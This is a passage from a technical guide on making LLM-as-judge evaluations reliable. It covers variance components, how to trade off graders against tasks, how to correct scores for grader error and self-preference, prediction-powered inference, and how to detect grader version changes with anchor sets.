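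An evaluator who only repeated runs with one prompt and model would see a median agreement of 0.93 between runs and might conclude that the scores were excellent. But the quirks of that prompt and model that persist across runs raise this agreement just as real differences do. Even unlimited runs would raise the coefficient only to 0.80, because more runs reduce only the last component. By the same formula, one prompt with four models would reach 0.89, so most of the gain from mixing prompts and models comes from the models.

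Kishore also gave the simulated models a preference for longer requests that the simulated human raters did not share. The average over four prompts and three models still looked sound, with a coefficient of 0.93, a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, and almost the same mean as the human scores. Because every model favoured length, the calculation treated that preference as a real difference between requests.

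Kishore found the bias only by subtracting the human scores from the models' scores and comparing the difference with length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation of length). Evaluators can run the same check on research reports that experts have scored, but they will find only the biases they think to look for.

### How well the predictions hold up

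Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied D studies to real models. In one test, three models acted as graders and classified 141 cases from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. Each model graded every case eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperature settings. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

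Graders' disagreements about particular cases made up 43.9% of the variation, while prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The figure for wording is probably too low, because the alternative prompts were close paraphrases written by a model. Disagreements about particular cases persisted with more capable graders, making up 60.6% of the variation among three leading models in a smaller follow-up, compared with 23.8% among the original three.

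Messing then projected the standard error of the overall safety rate for 360 designs. Compared with one prompt, one grader and one run, three prompts and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight runs with the three graders would cut it by only another 3%, for 120 times the original cost. Without spending more, an evaluator could lower the standard error by 9% by grading fewer cases with more graders.

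These figures are projections, and Messing's other tests give some idea of how far to trust them:

- **Small pilots.** Messing took 30 cases and three prompts from a study of political ideology and used them to predict the error variance of the full design, which had 150 cases and five prompts. The prediction was within 5.8% when graders compared two answers, but 25.5% too low when they scored single answers. Both pilots put the sources of error in the right order. The pilot cases came from the full dataset, so this was not a test on new data.
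- **A test with an answer key.** On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the budget that the D study recommended halved the error of the usual single-prompt design at the same cost. At least 98% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value, compared with 91% to 93% for the usual designs. The questions needed no grader, so the result supports the method but not any particular number of graders.
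- **A comparison with people.** Nine people judged 50 responses about state institutions. Single combinations of model, prompt and temperature matched the majority verdict 66% to 84% of the time, with an average of 77.7%. Averaging over models and temperatures, as the D study recommended, reached 80% and beat 73% of the single combinations. On 50 responses, the gain over the average combination amounts to about one extra correct verdict.

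D studies therefore seem good at identifying where to spend money but less good at predicting exactly how much the spending will help. Messing suggests treating projections from a pilot as accurate to within 20% to 30%.

### Why more ratings cannot replace more answers

Rating the same answer again requires no new tasks, but it has a limit, which Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) explain with a two-stage model in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*. In the first stage, a student's ability affects the quality of each answer. Each answer has an "ideal rating", the score an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give it. In the second stage, actual raters give scores that differ from the ideal rating because of their severity and inconsistency.

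More ratings of an answer help to pin down its ideal rating. But even if every ideal rating were known exactly, the student would have answered only a few questions and might have done better or worse on others. In the simplest version of the model:

error variance = variation between answers ÷ answers + rating error ÷ (answers × ratings per answer)

The same applies when a language model replaces the student. Suppose the quality of the model's research reports has a variance of 2.0, and each rating adds an error variance of 1.3. With ten reports rated once each, the model's average score has an error variance of 0.33. Unlimited ratings of the same ten reports would reduce this to 0.20, but rating 20 reports once each would reduce it to 0.165.

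The many-facet Rasch model, in its usual form, leaves out the ideal rating and treats every rating as independent evidence about the student. Its estimates therefore appear to grow more precise without limit as raters are added, even though the student answers no more questions. An evaluator who uses this model with several graders per report will get confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Patz and colleagues applied their own model to a mathematics test taken by 557 fifth-grade students in Florida. They reported 95% intervals for the ability of five students:

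| Data | Ratings per student | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, 2 ratings each | 6 | 2.47 |
| 11 questions, 2 ratings each | 22 | 1.71 |
| 11 questions, 6 ratings each | 66 | 1.69 |

Adding eight questions narrowed the intervals by 31%, while tripling the ratings narrowed them by only 1%. For two of the five students, the extra ratings widened the interval. These ratings came from raters working under other arrangements, some of whom scored to a different standard. Six ratings from raters who agreed more closely might therefore have helped more.

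Extra rubric items have a similar limit. A 20-item rubric gives a fuller picture of one report than a 10-item rubric, but it does not show how the model would handle another research question. New items also change what the total measures, so an evaluator should add them because they matter, not just to raise a reliability coefficient.

### When the aim is to rank models

Adding tasks reduces the random error that comes from the particular tasks and answers sampled, but it doesn't reduce the bias from a severe grader that scores all of them. The confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value. In Messing's simulations, the standard 95% interval contained the true score 42% of the time with few cases and 7% with many.

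A shared grader's general severity does not affect the ranking, but the grader may also be harsher on some models than on others, for example because it dislikes one model's style. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect by having nine models score answers from 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt setups each. Anand's error formula for ranking is:

error = model × task ÷ tasks + model × grader ÷ graders + model × task × grader ÷ (tasks × graders) + run variation ÷ (tasks × graders × runs)

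Only the second term does not shrink as tasks are added. With one grader and unlimited tasks, the coefficient can therefore rise no higher than:

ceiling = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + model × grader)

With the six current models as graders, the ceiling was 0.92 on questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.798 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench ceiling fell to 0.60 when Anand added three graders, one deliberately weak and another outdated. The ceiling disappears if the evaluator treats the grader as fixed, but the ranking then reflects only that grader's scores.

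As reliability approaches the highest level a given number of graders can reach, each further gain requires many more questions. When graders used MT-Bench's own instructions and scale, two graders with 30 questions reached a reliability coefficient of 0.75, while one grader needed 77 questions to match it. Reaching 0.78 took either three graders with 30 questions or one grader with 209. One grader could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

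Better scoring instructions can help as much as extra graders. On the same MT-Bench questions, replacing a general 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of graders needed to reach 0.80 from 18 to three. Anand did not test yes/no rubrics, but Patel, Rezende and McClain's results in *GIM* (2026) suggest that specific items may reduce favouritism. Most of their 820 problems have rubrics, typically with six separately scored criteria. Five graders differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points but ranked 53 model setups almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.996. Part of that agreement arises because the setups varied widely in ability, which made them easier to rank.

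An evaluator can also use several graders without extra grading calls by rotating them over the tasks. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MT-Bench with five models that served as both contestants and graders. It measured how often each method put a different model first than the ranking by all five graders on all the data. With five grading calls per question, this happened in 51% of repeated samples with a single grader, 33% with a grader chosen at random for each answer, 27% when all five graders scored one answer, and 20% when the graders rotated over five answers.

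The comparison counts only grading calls. Rotation used five answers per question, while the alternative used one answer scored by all five graders. For long research reports, writing four more answers could cost more than grading them. In that case, the evaluator can collect one report per model on each task, use the same grader for every model within a task, and rotate graders between tasks. Rotation cancels differences between the graders on the panel but leaves any bias they share.

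### Temperature and repeat runs

A low temperature makes repeated verdicts more alike, but Kishore points out that it doesn't reduce differences between prompts or models. Like greedy decoding, it can also hide cases where two verdicts are almost equally likely.

Repeat runs can also agree because the system returns cached responses instead of grading again. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeat calls returned cached responses, so the variation between runs appeared to be zero. Anand noticed because the responses had the same identifiers. An evaluator should turn off response caching before measuring how consistent a grader is.

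When a grader's verdicts genuinely vary between runs, the first few repeats help most. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared small numbers of runs with the majority verdict of 50 runs by the same grader. One run matched that verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three runs and reaching 95% took 11, but the 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the grader's own majority verdict, which may still be wrong.

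Since some answers are much harder to grade than others, giving each the same number of runs wastes calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more runs to the answers whose scores vary most. For yes/no items, a simple version is to run each item twice and add a third run only if the first two verdicts differ. This always gives the same majority verdict as three runs, because a third run cannot overturn two that agree. If the first two runs differ on 10% of items, this takes an average of 2.1 calls per item instead of three.

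### A budget for the research reports

Suppose several models each write one report on each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator wants to rank the models by their average score on the ten-item rubric. One language model grades every item in separate calls, so each model under evaluation requires 1,000 grading calls. The components below are invented for illustration, in squared points on the ten-point scale:

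| Source | Assumed variance |
|---|---|
| Models (real differences) | 0.30 |
| Model × task, including the luck of a single report | 2.0 |
| Model × grader | 0.06 |
| Model × task × grader | 1.0 |
| Runs | 0.3 |

The difficulty of the tasks and the grader's general severity are missing because they affect every model equally. For the starting design:

error = 2.0 ÷ 100 + 0.06 + 1.0 ÷ 100 + 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.093

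coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.093) = 0.76

The smallest difference between two models that the evaluation can reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2 × error), or 0.85 points. Anand prefers this figure to the coefficient because it does not depend on the variance between models, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen of them. The table compares ways to spend the same number of calls or twice as many:

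| Design | Grading calls per model | Coefficient | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one grader per item | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 50 tasks, two graders per item | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 100 tasks, two graders taking half the tasks each | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 100 tasks, one grader per item, two runs | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 200 tasks, one grader per item | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
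| 100 tasks, two graders per item | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

A second run adds almost no reliability. Adding a second grader improves reliability more than doubling the tasks does, and splitting the tasks between two graders provides most of that gain without extra calls. Doubling the tasks also requires each model to write another 100 reports.

Adding a second grader improves reliability more than doubling the number of tasks if the model × grader component is larger than the model × task component divided by the current number of tasks. Here the first figure is 0.06 and the second is 2.0 ÷ 100 = 0.02, so a second grader is the better choice. With only 20 tasks, the second figure would be 0.10, and doubling the tasks would be better.

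Using a different grader model for each item could reverse the answer. The figure of 0.06 applies when one grader prefers the same models on all ten items, so its preferences add up. If ten different graders had unrelated preferences of the same size, the component would be a tenth as large, 0.006. With the other components unchanged, the starting design would have a coefficient of 0.88. Doubling the tasks would raise it to 0.93, and adding a second grader to each item would raise it to 0.91. Real graders share some preferences, so the true value probably lies between 0.006 and 0.06, and the evaluator has to measure it.

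Adding more tasks doesn't help someone who has to pass or fail a single report, because results on other tasks don't show whether that report meets a rubric item such as stating its sample size. A second grader does help, as do a few more runs when verdicts are unstable.

To check the prediction, the evaluator can run the chosen design twice, with new tasks and different graders the second time. If there are many models, the correlation between the two sets of scores should be close to the predicted coefficient. With only a few models, the evaluator should instead compare the gap between each pair of models across the two runs. For 100 tasks and two graders per item, the predicted error variance is 0.0565, so the two measurements of a gap should differ by less than 1.96 × √(4 × 0.0565), or 0.93 points, about 95% of the time. If larger differences are common, the G study underestimated at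 least one variance component, and the evaluator should re-estimate the components from the combined data.

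## Correcting scores for grader bias and detecting changes in graders

More tasks and runs make a score more precise but don't remove the grader's systematic errors. An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can remove much of this bias from an average score. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the reports being scored, and those rates can change whenever the evaluator adds a model to the evaluation or the provider updates the grader.

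### Correcting the rate for one item

In the test on "states the sample size", the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. If a share t of reports truly meets the item, the grader will on average mark this share as met:

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders:

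corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader marked the item as met in 69 of the 100 reports, so the corrected rate is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 ÷ 0.70 = 0.70, which matches the experts' rate.

The correction is tiny here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel when 70% of reports meet the item, but they cancel less at other rates. A model that truly meets the item in 90% of its reports would have an observed rate of 0.83, and one that meets it in 30% would have 0.41. The raw scores would put these models 0.42 apart instead of 0.60.

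The formula can also give impossible values. If this grader marked the item as met in only 15% of reports, the corrected rate would be −0.07, because a grader with a specificity of 0.80 would be expected to wrongly accept 20% of reports even if none met the item. Evaluators usually replace negative values with zero, but a clearly negative result suggests that the error rates used in the formula don't apply to these reports.

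### What the correction does to the interval

The error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty widens the interval. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, and n is the number of reports that only the grader scored. To estimate the error rates, experts labelled m₀ reports as unmet and m₁ as met.

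Suppose the grader scores 1,000 new reports and again marks 69% as met. Ignoring grader error gives an interval of 0.69 ± 0.03. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the corrected interval would be 0.70 ± 0.04. With error rates estimated from 30 reports that experts labeled unmet and 70 they labeled met, it is 0.70 ± 0.10. Scoring an unlimited number of new reports would narrow it only to ± 0.09, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of expert labels.

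If the 100 labelled reports are a random sample of the reports being scored, the evaluator could simply average the expert labels, which gives ± 0.09. The corrected grader's estimate is therefore slightly less precise than the average of the labels used to correct it. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.87 on both to beat the labels alone when 70% of reports meet the item. They tested seven models on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

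The correction is more useful when the labels come from other reports, such as last year's, whose average says nothing about the new ones.

### From corrected items to a corrected total

To correct an average total, the evaluator multiplies each item's corrected rate by its weight and adds the results. If all ten items have an observed rate of 0.69 and the same error rates, the average total rises from 6.9 to 7.0. This works even when errors are correlated across items, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

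The total's interval depends on how the errors in the ten corrected rates are correlated. It would be ± 0.3 points if the errors were unrelated, but ± 1.0 if they all moved together. The evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by using the bootstrap, which involves drawing whole reports at random with replacement, recalculating every rate and the total, repeating this thousands of times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method for a grader that judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were alike. Each of its 10,000 repetitions resampled the 82 papers under review and drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals include uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the estimates of the grader's accuracy.

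The correction is meant for averages, not single reports. Applied to one report's total, it becomes (total − 2) ÷ 0.7, which turns nine points into ten and ten points into 11.4. Correcting the item rates also doesn't correct an all-or-nothing score, because item rates don't show how many reports meet every item. For an all-or-nothing score, the evaluator can treat "passes the whole rubric" as a single yes/no item and measure the grader's error rates on it.

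### When error rates differ between models

The most serious problem arises when an evaluator uses error rates measured on one model's reports to correct another model's scores. Suppose a second model also states the sample size in 70% of its reports, but writes so fluently about its data that the grader often misses an omission, and specificity is only 0.60. The observed rate is then 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75, and correcting it with the first model's error rates gives (0.75 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.79. The two models state the sample size equally often, yet the correction widens the gap between their scores from 0.06 to 0.09.

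Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general formula for this error:

bias = [t × difference in sensitivity − (1 − t) × difference in specificity] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The differences are the model's own rates minus the borrowed ones, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. In the example, the bias is 0.30 × 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.09. A less accurate grader makes the denominator smaller and the bias larger. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both models doesn't help either, because it gives a specificity of 0.70 and corrected rates of 0.65 and 0.75, which are even further apart.

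Fiedler shows that this can reverse a real comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a grader judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer without seeing which option they chose. The answer key provided the truth. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen was:

| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
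| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.046 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. In biology, the grader accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's error rates to both models turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain deficit. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the grader barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

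The maths result is more worrying, because a check beforehand would not have ruled out using a shared correction. Sensitivity plus specificity was 0.12 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, but the interval for that difference included zero. Using the shared correction still led to the conclusion that Qwen was better, when the two models were actually tied.

With a small sample, a check for whether the grader's specificity differs between two models can easily miss a real difference. If the grader catches 24 of 30 omissions by one model and 18 of 30 by the other, the difference in specificity is 0.20, but its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43. Experts would have to label about 80 omissions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

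### Graders that favour their own family

A grader's error rates can differ between models because it favours its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer questions and grade one another on yes/no items. They divided the rate at which each grader marked unmet items as met in its own answers by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

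| Grader | Programming tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The programming items were software tests with known results, so careful wording of the items does not prevent favouritism. GPT-5's ratio of 20 exaggerates the practical effect because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes, judging 97% of these items correctly. Part of the ratio may also arise because a strong programmer's remaining bugs are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar grading difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups that included answers from GPT-5.

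HealthBench is more like the research reports, and its ratios are much smaller. GPT-5's ratio of 1.54 would raise the rate of wrongly accepted items from 0.20 to 0.31, and the shared correction would then give a model with a true rate of 0.70 a score of 0.75. On the benchmark itself, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency explains. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that few evaluators would choose as a grader, gave itself the largest such bonus, almost 11 points. These figures were measured against the majority vote of five models, so they could leave out any bias that most of the five share.

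Majority voting by five graders from different families reduced favouritism on a set of objective instructions but did not remove it. Choosing a grader from an unrelated family avoids self-preference, but error rates can still differ for other reasons. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 3 is from its own family. Evaluators therefore need expert labels for every model in a close comparison, whichever grader they use.

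### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses those labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the grader's average and adds the average gap between experts and grader:

corrected rate = grader's average on unlabelled reports + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on labelled reports

Suppose the grader marks the item as met in 75% of the fluent model's 1,000 reports. Experts label another 100 of that model's reports and mark the item as met in 70, while the grader marks it as met in 75 of the same 100. The corrected rate is 0.75 + (0.70 − 0.75) = 0.70. The grader's low specificity does not bias this rate because the expert labels come from the model being scored.

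A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

corrected rate = expert average on labelled reports + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled reports − grader's average on labelled reports)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is the same as ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. It uses the λ with the smallest variance, so a poor grader has little influence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no verdicts and large random samples, no method is more precise than PPI++ without further information about the answers. They also prove that even ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect.

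Their formulas give these intervals for the original grader, with 1,000 unlabelled and 100 labelled reports:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| Expert labels alone | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.70 ± 0.08 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

With PPI++, the 100 labels give about as much precision as 178 labels used alone. This gain is useful but far from enough to replace the experts, and it is smaller with a worse grader. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison and graders that were often not much better than chance. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. But by the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the graders seem to have added no precision.

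Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled and unlabelled reports, but the share of reports that meet the item can differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between expert and grader scores is the same in both sets, which normally means that the labelled reports must be a random sample of the ones being scored.

Suppose the evaluator labels older, weaker reports, of which only 40% meet the item. With its usual error rates, the grader marks 48% of them as met, a gap of −0.08. Adding this gap to the new reports' observed rate of 0.69 gives 0.61, while Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct rate of 0.70. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, since evaluators often reuse old labels while the quality of new answers changes.

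PPI++ with fresh labels for each model is usually better for comparing models, because it doesn't assume that a grader treats every model alike. It also works on graded scores and can correct a report's total directly, including under an all-or-nothing rule. In Fiedler's tests, it estimated Gemma's lead at −0.009 in maths and +0.149 in biology. The biology estimate has the right sign but is much too high, and its interval, 0.059 to 0.237, just excludes the true 0.048. With such a poor grader, PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those.

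### Graded scales and pass marks

To correct scores on a six-level scale, the evaluator has to estimate how often each true level receives each of the other five scores. That takes 30 error rates, compared with two for a two-level scale. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a grader that avoided extreme scores gave 312 of 1,000 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one. Correcting with 200 labelled papers reduced the estimate to 265, but made estimates for that level vary about five times as much between repetitions of the simulation.

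A simpler method is to adjust each score with a set of anchor answers that people have already scored. Sunkavalli tried this with the Brazilian essays and found that most of the benefit came from the first few anchors:

| Adjustment | Anchor essays | Average error on other essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
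| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Also match the spread of scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the graders. The most flexible method did worse than the simple ones because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchors.

The remaining error is too large for decisions about single essays. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest low-cost grader, Amazon's Nova Lite, initially failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passes. Subtracting the average difference, estimated from 100 anchors, reduced these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%. The adjusted grader still disagreed with the human pass/fail result on 26% of essays. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human scores, but the result doesn't justify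 letting the grader make pass/fail decisions alone.

A constant adjustment is inadequate partly because a grader's severity can depend on the quality of the work. Across four sets of English essays, graders were harsher on better essays in two sets, more lenient on them in one, and showed no clear pattern in the other. Severity also depends on the rubric. On the same essays, replacing the five-part rubric with a single overall score changed some graders' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. An adjustment measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

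### Pinned versions and changes after updates

A correction can become wrong when the grader changes. Evaluators can reduce this risk by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated release instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. The provider can still withdraw a dated release. During Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English essays. Evaluators can avoid losing access this way by running an open model on their own computers.

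Moving to a new version can change scores considerably. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of successive models on the same essays:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so past updates do not predict the next one. A developer who switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two evaluations would see scores drop by 133 points even if the answers had not changed. Adjusting each version's scores with its own 100 anchors removed this false drop on average, and the error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases.

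These versions were announced. Sunkavalli also had the models rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals to detect unannounced changes, and found none apart from the loss of access. This is weak evidence about longer periods, because all the checks took place during data collection.

### Rescoring an anchor set

To detect a change, the evaluator can have the old and new versions of the grader score the same anchor answers and test whether the average difference is zero. This test doesn't require expert labels, although labels show which version is more accurate. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the test with 20 anchor essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 anchors. Monitoring agreement with human scores was less effective. With 20 anchors, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the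 time, and it could not show the size or direction of the change.

Twenty anchors are far too few to detect a change in a grader on a single yes/no item. Suppose an update lowers a grader's specificity from 0.80 to 0.60, so that 20% of unmet reports change from "unmet" to "met" and no verdicts change the other way. A test of changed verdicts then needs at least six changes to reach significance at the usual 5% level. The chance of seeing that many is only about 20% with 20 unmet anchors, but 95% with 50. If 30% of reports fail each item, the evaluator needs about 170 anchor reports to have 50 unmet ones per item.

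Anchor reports also become outdated. A grader can score the old reports as before but make different mistakes on a new model's reports, as in the example with the fluent model. The evaluator should add newly labelled reports whenever a new model joins the comparison, while keeping enough old ones to detect changes in the grader itself.

### Seeding, as in exam marking

Exam boards monitor examiners during marking as well as before it. Pinot de Moira describes a system in which examiners must qualify on each question every day by correctly marking answers that a senior examiner has already marked. For short questions, the software then mixes more pre-marked answers, called seeds, into the examiner's work. An examiner who gets too many seeds wrong within a set time must stop marking that question and discuss it with a senior examiner before continuing. For essays, the software checks for disagreements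 between two examiners who marked the same answer.

The same system suits separate graders because an evaluator can stop one item's grader while the other nine continue. Models do not get tired, so daily tests matter less, but seeds can reveal faults elsewhere in the process. If a software update starts dropping tables from the reports, seeds that pass through the same conversion will lose their tables too. A separate test on stored text would miss the problem.

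The evaluator has to choose how many misses should stop the grader. Suppose a grader normally gets 13% of verdicts wrong, each batch contains 20 seeds, and the rule is to stop the grader after six misses in a batch. This rule would stop the grader in about 4% of batches at its normal error rate, and in 42% if that rate doubled. At the doubled rate, the chance of stopping it within three batches would be about 80%. The seeds have to differ between batches, because a consistent grader would mostly give the same verdicts on repeated seeds.

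When a grader fails such a check, the evaluator should find the cause, remeasure its error rates and regrade the affected reports. If the old version of the grader is no longer available, regrading every model's reports with the new one is safer than mixing scores from both.

### What to report for each item

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluator corrected it and which sources of uncertainty its interval includes. In two applications, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of grader and prompt. In a checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to report error rates with intervals, to state whether they used the same correction for different models, and to make weaker claims when the grader is poor or treats the models differently.

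The table adapts these recommendations to one item, using the two models from this section. Some details are invented.

| What to disclose | Example for "states the sample size" |
|---|---|
| Wording and weight | Full text of the item, worth 1 of 10 points |
| Grader | Model and dated version, full prompt, temperature, separate scoring, one run |
| Relation to the models scored | Different family from both |
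| Expert labels | 100 randomly chosen reports per model, two experts each, 90% agreement before discussion |
| Sensitivity | Model A: 63 of 70. Model B: 63 of 70 |
| Specificity | Model A: 24 of 30. Model B: 18 of 30 |
| Observed rate | Model A: 0.69. Model B: 0.75 |
| Corrected rate and method | Model A: 0.70 ± 0.07. Model B: 0.70 ± 0.08. PPI++ with separate labels for each model |
| What the interval covers | Choice of reports and of labelled reports, but not differences between experts |
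| Missing verdicts | Number of "cannot assess" verdicts and unusable outputs, and how they counted |
| Monitoring | Date of the last anchor test, number of anchors, and verdicts that changed in each direction |

The difference between the corrected rates is 0.00 ± 0.10, so the evaluator should not claim that Model B is better on this item, even though its observed rate is higher. For the total score, the report also needs to state the rule for combining items and give an interval that allows for correlated errors. Publishing the individual verdicts and expert labels lets others recalculate both results.
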